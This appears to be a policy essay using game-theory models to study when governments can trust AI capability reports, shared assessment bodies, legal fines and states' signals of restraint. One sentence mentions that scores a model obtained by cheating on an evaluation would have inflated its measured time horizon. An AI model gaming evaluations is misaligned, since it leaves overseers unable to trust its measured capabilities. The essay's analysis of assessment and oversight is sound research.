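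If governments choose the test, they can pick the most informative one available. Suppose that test passes 5% of dangerous systems and fails 5% of safe ones. With the same weights as before, the governments' loss is 12.5, compared with 50 under the test that suits the developer. They clear 50% of systems, so the developer loses the extra clearances it would get from its preferred test.

Developers can reply, with good evidence, that they know best which tests draw out a capability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores had puzzled the company's researchers, did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. METR also relied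 on the company's help, including a guide for outside assessors on setting up its harness.

A government that ignored such knowledge could end up with a useless test. If a badly configured test passes every safe system and half of the dangerous ones, a system that passes still has a 33% chance of being dangerous. Governments would then have to block everything, and their loss would be 50 again.

But OpenAI's settings raised its model's score on a benchmark where a high score is good publicity. The episode is evidence that developers have this knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they would share it when a high score could stop a release. Governments could ask developers to propose setups, add their own, run them all and count the highest score. A developer would then gain nothing by proposing a weak setup. The rule would have to exclude scores obtained by cheating, since counting them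 would have given GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of over 270 hours.

A developer could still withhold its best setup. Governments can partly guard against this by requiring danger tests to use a harness and settings at least as strong as those behind the developer's products and advertised scores. A developer that reports 99.9% with one harness could not then submit the same model for a danger test with a weaker one. This rule works less well for abilities that no product relies on, because the developer may be the only one who knows that a better setup exists.

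## When do governments stop believing a shared assessment?

Instead of leaving testing to developers, governments can ask an assessment body to choose the tests, weigh the results and publish a finding for all of them to use. But someone may pressure the body through its funding, staff or sources, and governments usually can't see whether that has happened. They then have to guess at the body's motives, as they would with any other speaker.

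### A finding that someone else may have written

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an institution that announces how it will produce a report but follows that procedure only with some probability. When it doesn't, an interested party learns the truth and chooses the report's content. The audience sees the report but not who chose its content. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion when the probability is 1 and to cheap talk when it is 0.

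In the paper's example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and has the central bank report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and a small one otherwise. If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a vague report that is wrong a quarter of the time, and the firm earns no more on average than it would without one.

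If the bank is independent only with probability 2/3, good news from such a vague report would no longer persuade the firm to invest heavily. The leader therefore has to order a fully accurate report, and the firm's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. If that probability falls even slightly below 2/3, no report can persuade the firm to invest heavily, and the leader does best by telling it nothing.

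The clearance example has a similar breaking point. As before, half of all systems are dangerous, and governments clear a system if they put the chance of danger at 0.2 or less. Let x be the probability that the assessment body follows its procedure, and suppose that the procedure is always right. If an interested party takes over, it always writes "safe". Then:

"safe" findings per 100 systems = 50 safe systems + 50(1 − x) dangerous ones

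belief in danger after "safe" = 50(1 − x) ÷ [50 + 50(1 − x)] = (1 − x) ÷ (2 − x)

(1 − x) ÷ (2 − x) ≤ 0.2 only if x ≥ 0.75

| Chance that the body follows its procedure | Belief in danger after "safe" | Systems cleared, per 100 | Dangerous systems cleared, per 100 | Governments' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 55 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
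| 0.74 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Governments still act on the finding at 0.75, but at 0.74 they ignore it and block every system. This change hurts developers much more than governments, whose loss had already risen to 50. The owners of the 50 safe systems suffer most, because they lose the only finding that could have cleared them.

Reforms that make interference less likely can restore the body's influence, but better science can't, because the procedure is already perfect. The reforms also have to go far enough. Raising x from 0.74 to 0.76 restores the body's influence, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 changes no decision. A reformer who gradually strengthens a weak body may therefore see no result for years.

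If the interested party also designs the procedure, it won't choose a perfect one unless it has to. It would let one dangerous system in six pass at x = 0.90, and one in sixteen at 0.80. Either way, 12.5 dangerous systems end up with a "safe" finding and the governments' loss is 50, so, unlike the firm, they don't gain from mistrust. The firm gained because it had a middle option. Governments that could also allow a restricted release might gain too.

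Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden drops like this are common. Unless the interested party would be happy for the audience to know the truth in every case, there is some starting belief and some probability of independence at which a small decrease in that probability causes a large loss of influence. The drop rarely happens at full independence, so a body that governments trust almost completely can usually keep most of its influence if they begin to doubt it slightly.

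### Why governments stop believing at different times

Governments stop believing a shared assessment at different points, depending on how much danger each tolerates. A government that tolerates a probability of danger of up to 0.4 trusts "safe" findings until x, the probability that the assessment is free of interference, falls below 0.33. One that tolerates only 0.05 stops trusting them when x falls below 0.95. If a scandal lowered x to 0.85, the first government would still rely on the body and the second would ignore it, even though both have read the same findings and agree on how likely interference is.

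Governments may also disagree about who is interfering, so one can dismiss a body's reassurances while another dismisses its warnings. In the example, everyone suspects a party that wants clearance, so nobody doubts a finding of "dangerous". Suppose instead that a government thinks only 10% of systems are dangerous and suspects that a rival wants to halt its laboratories. If it believes there is more than a 44% chance that the rival wrote a warning, it still puts the chance of danger below 20% after reading the warning, and it carries on.

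Protection from interference matters most when the news is bad. A party that wants clearance gains nothing by interfering when the system is safe, because the finding would be "safe" anyway. The 2019 version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* shows a related result for reports to the public: if interference can be more likely in some circumstances than in others, the party that commissions the report especially wants it to be immune in bad ones. Even a developer might therefore support rules that stop it from influencing the body in a crisis, since governments would otherwise have little reason to believe its good news.

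All of this depends on what governments believe about x. Even a body that has never distorted a finding loses its influence if governments believe x is 0.7.

### Honest until it matters

Governments can rarely observe interference in an assessment, so they judge the body that produces it by its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how someone decides whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but some do so to exploit that credibility later.

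Suppose governments think there is an 80% chance that a body is independent and a 20% chance that it serves a company that cares about one particular system. A false finding on a routine matter would gain the company little and could expose the body before the important case, so the body publishes ten accurate findings first. Governments still put the chance that it is independent at 80%, because an independent body would have produced the same record. That is above the breaking point, so they believe the eleventh finding and clear the company's system, whether or not it is dangerous.

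A record of accurate findings is stronger evidence of honesty if a dishonest body would have had reason to falsify some of them. If the company's body would have falsified half of its earlier findings, and governments had learned the truth each time, five accurate ones would cut the chance of dishonesty from 20% to less than 1%. Governments can therefore learn more from a few past findings that hurt powerful interests than from many that hurt nobody. They can also make one big lie less rewarding, for instance by clearing an important system for only three months at a time.

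### Honest experts who hold back

An expert with no hidden motive may also mislead governments, because she wants them to listen to her next time. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) analyses an adviser who reports to the same decision-maker twice. She has imperfect evidence about which of two situations holds, and the decision-maker learns the truth after each round. An unbiased adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a biased one always pushes in the same direction.

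To apply this to AI, suppose governments think that half of experts are unbiased and the other half warn of danger whatever the evidence. An unbiased expert's evidence is right 90% of the time, and each system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If unbiased experts report their evidence truthfully, they are the only ones who answer "safe". The table shows how the first answer affects an expert's reputation and the weight of a later warning.

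| First answer | Chance that the expert is unbiased, as governments see it | Belief in danger after her next warning |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe", right or wrong | 100% | 90% |
| "Dangerous", and right | 47% | 62% |
| "Dangerous", and wrong | 9% | 52% |

Governments may start out believing there is a 50% chance that an expert is unbiased. Even if she is, a correct warning slightly damages her reputation, because biased experts give correct warnings more often than unbiased ones do. A mistaken "safe" does it no harm. If she expects next year's system to matter more than this year's, she has reason to keep quiet about this year's danger, although she and the governments want the same thing. But once unbiased experts answer "safe" regardless of the evidence, governments learn nothing from their reassurance. Morris shows that when the concern for reputation is strong enough, experts convey no information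 in equilibrium.

The direction depends on what governments suspect. Experts whom they might think too close to industry would protect themselves by exaggerating the danger.

Keeping past advice secret would remove this incentive, but it could do more harm than good. Morris points out that concern for reputation also makes biased advisers more careful, and that their past advice helps decision-makers identify them.

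### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned it, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, form its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, chairs a writing team of over 30 people.

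Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain how they produced the second edition, which appeared in February. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a group of senior researchers, to representatives of companies and civil society, and to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers decided which comments to accept, and the chair is ultimately responsible for the text.

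Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, France and the United Kingdom, nominated panel members, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Some nominees work for the state. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to Australia's Department of Industry. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support this one, and it isn't on the list of nominating countries.

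The writers decide the final text, so no government can strike out a sentence that embarrasses it. In the model, this should raise x. Governments can still influence the text through their nominees' comments, and Britain also through the secretariat, but they have to persuade the writers. Nothing in the published account suggests that a government or company distorted a finding. But readers of the finished text can't tell which comments changed it, so a suspicious government has to rely on the judgement and independence of the writers, above all the chair.

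The arrangement also leaves governments free to ignore inconvenient findings without contradicting themselves. According to the disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

Even independent writers rely on evidence from AI developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft, and such companies also produce many of the test results it summarises. Suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody interfered with the writing and a separate 78% chance that the developer's data are sound, and that either failure leads to a false "safe". The probability that the finding is reliable is then 0.95 × 0.78, or 0.74, which is just below the breaking point. Making the writers completely independent would raise it only to 0.78, while better access to the developer's data could raise it much more.

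Governments can also stop relying on a finding because it is old. The team published an interim update in October 2025 because AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as they wrote in an article that Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes. A government that ignores last year's finding for this reason isn't accusing anyone of dishonesty.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue where member states discuss policy. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and took up their posts in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and, according to the United Nations (2026), independently of any government, company or institution. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

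Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, which means they don't take instructions, but anyone looking for bias can still examine their careers. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) names the two Chinese members as Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. Its list of donors includes the Omidyar Network, a foundation, and the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain. None of these ties shows that anyone influenced the text. Bengio is involved in both this panel and the International AI Safety Report, so a government that distrusts him has the same reason to doubt both.

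The panel wrote a preliminary report in about six weeks and published it on 1 July 2026. At a United Nations briefing that day, Ressa described its contents as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that because 40 scientists have to agree, the text moves towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

Requiring unanimity makes warnings very credible and silence hard to interpret. Suppose the panel publishes a warning only if all 40 members accept it, and each member independently accepts a justified warning 98% of the time and an unjustified warning 50% of the time. The panel would then practically never publish an unjustified warning, but it would publish a justified one only 45% of the time. If governments initially put the probability of danger at 0.5, the absence of a warning lowers it only to 0.36. Real members discuss the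 evidence and persuade one another, so they should publish more of the justified warnings than this calculation implies.

Morris's experts hold back to protect their reputations, while the group Ressa describes publishes only what everyone accepts. The group's caution does less damage if readers know about it, because they can treat the text as a minimum, as Ressa told them to. Readers have more trouble allowing for that caution when a subject is missing or thinly covered. According to Fudan University, the panel listed the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons among the gaps in the evidence. A government can't tell from such a list whether the members lacked data or disagreed about what the data meant.

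The panel makes no policy recommendations either. Bengio said that recommendations would make its work "very politicized" and harm its ability to provide evidence, and Ressa said that their absence makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. This fits the theory fairly well, because governments have more reason to suspect that someone shaped a finding to justify a halt if the finding comes with a demand for one. Findings can't be completely separated from policy, however, because a government with a halt trigger knows what a finding of high capability would require.

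### Refusing to endorse is different from disbelieving

The American government began objecting before the panel had found anything. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported. The preliminary report came more than four months later, so he can't have been judging its accuracy. But the United States did sign the declaration of that month's New Delhi summit, along with 91 countries and international organisations, according to Brookings.

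In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, an audience that believes a finding acts on it. A real government can believe a finding and still refuse to endorse it, because endorsement would strengthen demands for rules it doesn't want. It can also endorse a text it doesn't intend to use. The list of supporters is therefore poor evidence of who believes an assessment. Better evidence would be a government changing a decision because of the assessment.

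Belief also matters more for some governments than for others. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian diplomat who co-chairs the Global Dialogue, said in Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries. Washington and Beijing need the panel least because they can question their own companies, while most of the other 191 UN members have little besides published assessments. If the panel lost its credibility, those members would lose the most information, but Washington and Beijing would still decide whether to halt a frontier laboratory.

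The panel presented its findings at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It plans shorter thematic briefs and a full report in 2027, and the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. China is building up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, according to a Brookings article on the summer's rival summits.

### What if governments had to approve every line?

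The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the International AI Safety Report, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), but neither AI body has adopted the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Bengio had this procedure in mind when he defended the UN panel's separation of science from policy. He said that people distort the truth when they mix it with preferences, and mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. People who had seen that wrangling advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. His account helps explain why the panel works as it does, but it is weak evidence about the IPCC. He gave no example of a finding that governments had changed, and a long argument over wording can leave the meaning intact or even make it clearer.

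The effect of government approval on a report's credibility depends on whether governments can insert false statements or only remove true ones. Suppose scientists detect every dangerous system and draft a warning about each one, but the governments responsible get four fifths of these warnings deleted. If half of all systems are dangerous, a system with no published warning still has a 44% chance of being dangerous (0.4 ÷ 0.9), so governments that accept at most a 20% chance can't clear a system just because the report has no warning about it. But they can fully believe any warning that remains, because nobody could add a false one.

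When governments with opposing interests must approve a report, there may be very little left to publish. If one blocks every finding of danger and its rival blocks every finding of safety, only undisputed background remains. This could easily happen if the United States and China had to approve comparisons of their own systems. Approval also takes time, and the UN panel's figures, which ran to May, already seemed old to Ressa on 1 July.

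A government that has approved a sentence can't easily claim later that foreign experts imposed it. This could be valuable if a finding triggers a halt, because the state concerned will be looking for reasons to reject the finding. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel give up this advantage in exchange for text that no government can veto.

An AI body could publish the scientists' draft next to the version that governments approve. Readers would see every deletion, so a government that removed a warning about its own laboratory would only draw attention to the warning. The government might instead pressure the scientists before they finished the draft, so that readers would have no earlier version to compare.

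## When do penalties and costly signals make a report credible?

An assessment body depends on what developers and states tell it, whatever procedure it adopts. Their reports become more believable if a false one would harm them, or if they back a true one with an action that a liar would lose too much by copying.

Michael Spence explained in 1973, with a model of the job market, how such an action can carry information. Employers would pay productive workers 2 and unproductive ones 1, but can't tell them apart. They therefore pay 2 to anyone with a certificate, even though the course adds nothing to anyone's work. Earning the certificate takes effort worth y from an unproductive worker and only y/2 from a productive one, and it raises either worker's pay by 1. If y is between 1 and 2, only productive workers find it worthwhile, and employers are right to trust it. If y is below 1, everyone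 gets the certificate and it tells employers nothing. The general condition is

cost to an honest party < gain from being believed < cost to a dishonest party

A bond that a developer forfeits if later tests contradict its report can make the report credible. Suppose being believed is worth 50 to a developer because it avoids a halt, and the later tests catch 60% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. With a bond of 100, a liar expects to lose 60 and an honest developer 2, so only honest developers post it. If the tests caught only 5% of dangerous systems, the bond would have to exceed 1,000 to deter lying.

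A donation to charity, however large, would not make a report credible. Honest developers would donate up to 50 to avoid a halt, but so would liars, and liars might donate more if the dangerous system is also the more valuable one.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) drew a similar distinction for national leaders. They can sink costs, which means taking a loss immediately, whatever happens later, for instance by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a threat in public so that voters would punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits it is a puzzle why some real leaders bluff.

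Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. A signal reveals what someone already wants, while a commitment changes what they will want to do later. A government that spends heavily on a testing centre has sunk a cost. If it promises voters that the centre will publish every result, it has tied its hands, and it loses little as long as it keeps the promise.

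### False reports that governments can still decode

Exact capability scores aren't credible as cheap talk, where lying has no cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that when lying is costly, reports are still false, but the reader can infer the truth from many of them. Lying may be costly because an audit could expose it and lead to a penalty, because falsifying data takes work, or because the sender dislikes lying.

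In the earlier example, the developer wanted restrictions lower than its true capability t by the bias b. Now it also pays for the distance between the score r that it reports and the truth:

reporter's loss = (a − (t − b))² + k(r − t)²

Here a is the restriction the developer gets, and k is how heavily lying weighs. The developer understates its score until a slightly bigger lie would hurt it as much as it helps. For most systems, this happens when the reported score is about b ÷ k below the true one. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, a developer with a true score of 0.60 reports 0.55, and the government adds 0.05 back and imposes a restriction of 0.60. The developer gains nothing from the lie, but it can't safely report the truth, because the government would take a report of 0.60 to mean 0.65.

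Developers near the bottom of the scale run out of lower scores to report. Kartik proves that some of them must therefore send the same report, however costly lying is. His model describes a sender that wants to look strong, and the table adapts his formulas to a developer that wants to look weak.

| Bias | Weight of lying cost | Decodable scores are too low by | Systems that all report 0 | Remaining variance |
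|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 (cheap talk) | – | – | 0.0159 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Up to 0.20 | Below 0.20 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 1 | Up to 0.05 | Below 0.07 | 0.00003 |
| 0.25 | 0 (cheap talk) | – | – | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 1 | Up to 0.24 | Below 0.34 | 0.0033 |

At a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk conveys nothing, this penalty for lying removes about 96% of the uncertainty. So a penalty can make reports informative even if it doesn't make anyone honest. But the government has to know both the bias and the size of the penalty to correct the reports. If it overestimates the penalty, it will add too little back to the reported scores. A newcomer that reports its true score will also look more dangerous than it is, because the government will adjust that score upward too.

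Kartik's result depends on bigger lies costing disproportionately more. A fine with a low cap doesn't meet this condition, because the fine stops rising once a lie is big enough to draw the maximum.

### Are the legal fines large enough?

A fine deters a false report only if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the lie × penalty ≥ gain from the lie

A hypothetical company has a turnover of $20 billion a year. An honest report would delay its new model by three months and cost it $300 million in profit. The regulator audits half of all reports and detects 40% of the lies in those it audits, so a liar has a 20% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to be at least $1.5 billion for the expected penalty to match the $300 million the company would keep by lying.

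The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses nearly identical words. These laws therefore prohibit a false claim about capability only if it bears on catastrophic risk. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Both also exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

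California caps its fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from its original limits of $10 million and $30 million. California's bill also started with a $10 million maximum, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The New York Law Journal (2025) called New York's stakes "modest" and noted that the state's attorney general can sue large developers over false statements. California's penalties likewise apply only to large developers.

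The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher maximum fine. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

For the hypothetical company, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance of getting caught | Longest delay the fine would stop it from lying to avoid |
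|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | 1.5 hours |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | 1.5 hours |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | 4 hours |
| European Union | $600 million | $120 million | 36 days |

The American fines would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, because $1 million is one three-hundredth of what it gains by lying. A California court would have to count 1,500 separate violations for the fines to reach $1.5 billion. The European fine could deter the lie only if the chance of getting caught rose to 50%. These figures depend on the assumed profits, but the assumptions would have to be very different for $1 million to matter to a company of this size.

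A company caught lying risks more than a fine. If the company is worth $200 billion, a fall of just 0.75% in its value would cost it $1.5 billion. Whether exposure would cause that fall depends on whether the company overstated or understated what its model can do. Customers have reason to leave if they paid for a capability that doesn't exist, but they may be pleased to learn that the model is more capable than the company admitted, unless the model later causes harm. Concern for reputation therefore probably discourages overstatement more than it discourages understatement, which is the lie that matters near a halt trigger.

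Personal liability could deter lies with a much smaller penalty, because the penalty has to outweigh only what the person who signs the report would gain by lying. If a manager would earn a $2 million bonus for an on-time release and faces the same 20% chance of being caught, a personal loss of $10 million would be enough, and losing a career might deter almost as much. But managers who fear liability may prefer not to know what their model can do. The good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect managers who avoided testing, unless courts decide that failing to test was unreasonable.

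Raising the chance of detection makes all these penalties more effective. Audits can do this. California's law also protects certain employees who report violations to the attorney general or federal authorities, and requires developers to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years. If such measures raised the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, the penalty needed to deter a false report would fall from $1.5 billion to $500 million.

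### Can states make credible promises about powerful AI?

No regulator can fine the United States or China for misleading the other, so each has to use costly signals to make its reports credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. A rival that isn't convinced might attack before the United States gains that advantage.

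In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. Suppose war would cost each side 30, an aggressive United States would gain 100 from domination, a restrained one would gain nothing from it, and the rival would lose 120 by being dominated. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost:

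| Kind of cost | When the signalling state pays | Example | Can it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, if breaking the promise costs at least 100 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
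| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips held in a country that can seize them | Yes, if at least 100 is at stake |

The examples of sunk and installment costs come from signals of willingness to fight. Both kinds of cost fail Spence's test as signals of restraint, because an aggressive state would give up anything that a restrained one would. A restrained United States would give up as much as 30 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 130, since it would also keep its chance to dominate.

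Tied hands work without revealing which kind of state the rival faces. Both kinds make the promise, and both keep it if the penalty for breaking it is at least 100. In Martin's terms, this is commitment rather than signalling. Patell and Guest find that a promise can also expose an aggressive state, but only if that state prefers an early war to holding overwhelming power and not using it. That preference would be odd, though the state might have it because it fears that the rival will catch up.

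One obstacle is that a promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when it may no longer care what other countries think of it. Billions of dollars held as security might also seem trivial if AI had made the country vastly richer. The other obstacle is that intentions change, through elections or because leaders see dominance within reach. In the example, the rival attacks despite a convincing promise if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance (30 ÷ 120) that a restrained United States will turn aggressive.

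Patell and Guest think that restraint is more feasible when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival will attack unless it puts the chance of US domination below 25%. It sees an 80% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, an 80% chance that the United States would get there first and a 50% chance that the United States would then dominate others. The product is 32%, so the rival attacks. To bring it below 25%, the United States has to lower only the last figure, from 50% to 39%. Modest measures, such as regular diplomacy and stronger congressional control over the use of force, might together achieve that. Putting chips or other assets in escrow is much more speculative. Patell and Guest say that it lies far outside normal national security policy and that a dominant state might take its assets back by force.

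### Signals of intent and signals of capability

Patell and Guest's signals concern a state's future actions, whereas a capability report describes what an AI system can do. When a developer claims that a certain version of a model can't break into a protected server, the claim is already true or false, and later evidence may show which. A state can sincerely promise to stop at a halt trigger and still fail to do so a year later. Even a completely reliable promise doesn't tell anyone whether the system has reached the trigger.

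The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes a promise to stop slightly more credible if it appears in the framework, because the company can be fined for breaking it. But the maximum fines are small, and the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A signal of restraint can also reveal information about capability. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons to reassure rivals, those rivals might conclude that it knew of new AI capabilities. The change could then speed up the race instead of slowing it.

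*Decoding Intentions*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), testing facilities (sunk costs), long-term accounting for AI chips (installment costs) and investment in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs). An observer would learn very little from some of these. A testing facility costs a careless developer as much as a careful one, and both may want one in order to improve their products. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting models to follow instructions, which developers and governments would fund anyway. An observer could learn something about motives only from spending that self-interest doesn't explain.

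CSET's case studies cover military AI, "democratic AI" and companies' releases of language models. When the US government promotes AI that respects human rights and privacy, it signals its values but risks alienating partners who don't share them and being accused of hypocrisy. Companies may think of costs differently from governments, and officials may misread a signal if they don't understand the technology well enough. Signals can also contradict one another. When Trump publicly rejected guardrails while his negotiators were discussing them, Chinese officials had to guess which message to believe.

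### What does a voluntary pause reveal?

When a company holds back a model, it may be showing that it cares about safety, or it may simply be protecting itself. A careless company would also hold the model back if

sales lost < lawsuits avoided + reputation gained

A careless company will pause only if the pause costs less than the company gains from avoiding lawsuits and improving its reputation. A careful company also values preventing harm to other people, so it will accept a larger loss. Suppose avoiding the lawsuits is worth $100 million, the gain in reputation is worth $50 million, and the careful company values preventing the harm at $200 million. A pause that costs between $150 million and $350 million then shows that the company is careful. A cheaper pause doesn't show this, because a careless company would also do it.

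In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, citing worry about cyberattacks. Holding back such a capable model must have cost the company some sales, and nothing suggests that the stated worry was insincere. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research, and Anthropic was already using Mythos internally. In the hypothetical example, stopping all use might cost $300 million and withholding the model from sale only $120 million, in which case only stopping all use would be evidence of care. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's decision was evidence of care without knowing what the company gave up and what it expected to gain.

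A company could make a pause more informative by also stopping internal use, letting an outsider confirm this, and naming in advance the test result that would end the pause. If it doesn't name a result, the company can resume when a competitor catches up and say that this was always the plan.

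## Do more reporters, audiences or intermediaries bring out more of the truth?

Penalties and costly signals deter lying. Governments can also do without these deterrents and change who hears a report, who else reports, or who passes the report on. Economists developed the models for these cases without AI in mind, and the numbers in the AI examples are invented.

### One statement for two audiences

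*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker with two listeners, each of whom acts on what they believe. Suppose an AI lab is either strong or weak, and only the lab knows which. If investors think it is strong, a strong lab gains 5 and a weak one 2. If regulators think it is strong, they impose restrictions, and a strong lab loses 3 and a weak one 4, perhaps because a weak lab can less easily afford to comply.

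In a private meeting with investors, both kinds of lab claim to be strong, so the investors learn nothing. In a private meeting with regulators, both claim to be weak. But if the lab can make only one statement, and both audiences hear it, then:

strong lab's gain from saying "strong" = 5 − 3 = 2

weak lab's gain from saying "strong" = 2 − 4 = −2

Each lab now does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because the lab wants to overstate its strength to one audience and understate it to the other. If regulation became so harsh that being thought strong lowered a strong lab's payoff by 6 instead of 3, as it might near a halt trigger, both kinds of lab would say "weak".

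The lab also has to tell both audiences the same thing. If it writes a full report on internal use for officials and a shorter one for the public, it could make different claims in each. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the same statement about capability in both versions and keeping only the supporting details from the public.

A lab may prefer to say nothing in public. Suppose investors would back it without further information and regulators would leave it alone. By staying vague, a strong lab gets a payoff of 5 instead of 2, and a weak one gets 2 instead of 0. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to refuse to talk publicly, though it might still make meaningless statements in private. Regulators would have to require a public statement, and even then every lab might publish the same vague one.

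Publicity can also destroy an honest private channel. Suppose regulators help strong labs protect their models from theft, so a strong lab gains 3 when regulators know that it is strong. A weak lab still loses 4 if they think so. Both kinds would then tell regulators the truth in private, and what happens in public depends on how badly the weak lab needs investors:

| Value of looking strong to investors (strong lab / weak lab) | Value of looking strong to regulators (strong lab / weak lab) | Who learns the truth in private | Who learns it in public |
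|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 2 | −3 / −4 | Nobody | Both |
| 5 / 2 | 3 / −4 | Regulators | Both |
| 5 / 6 | 3 / −4 | Regulators | Nobody |

In the last row, the weak lab publicly claims to be strong because it gains 6 from investors and loses only 4 to regulation. Regulators therefore learn less than they would from a private report.

If there are only two kinds of lab, a lab that has reason to be honest with each of two audiences in private also has reason to be honest with both together in public. McLean (2008), in a master's thesis titled *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third kind of speaker and found cases in which a speaker can credibly share information in private but none in public. This can happen when the speaker is willing to tell an audience only part of what it knows.

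Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in a laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. Speakers conveyed more information when an honest equilibrium existed than when the only equilibrium was uninformative, and adding a second audience clearly changed communication between the speaker and the first audience.

Farrell and Gibbons suggest that making every statement in talks between states public could leave nothing but posturing. This supports keeping messages on the US–China incident channel confidential, at least at first, because an official may be willing to tell a foreign counterpart, but not the public, that a laboratory lost control of a model.

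### A second reporter on the same question

Governments can also consult a second source. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let a decision-maker consult two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing experts, the decision-maker can even learn the full truth if they can rebut each other in a longer debate. A government that has heard from a developer wanting lighter rules for the whole industry therefore gains nothing by consulting another developer that wants the same, but does gain by consulting a competitor that wants the first developer restricted.

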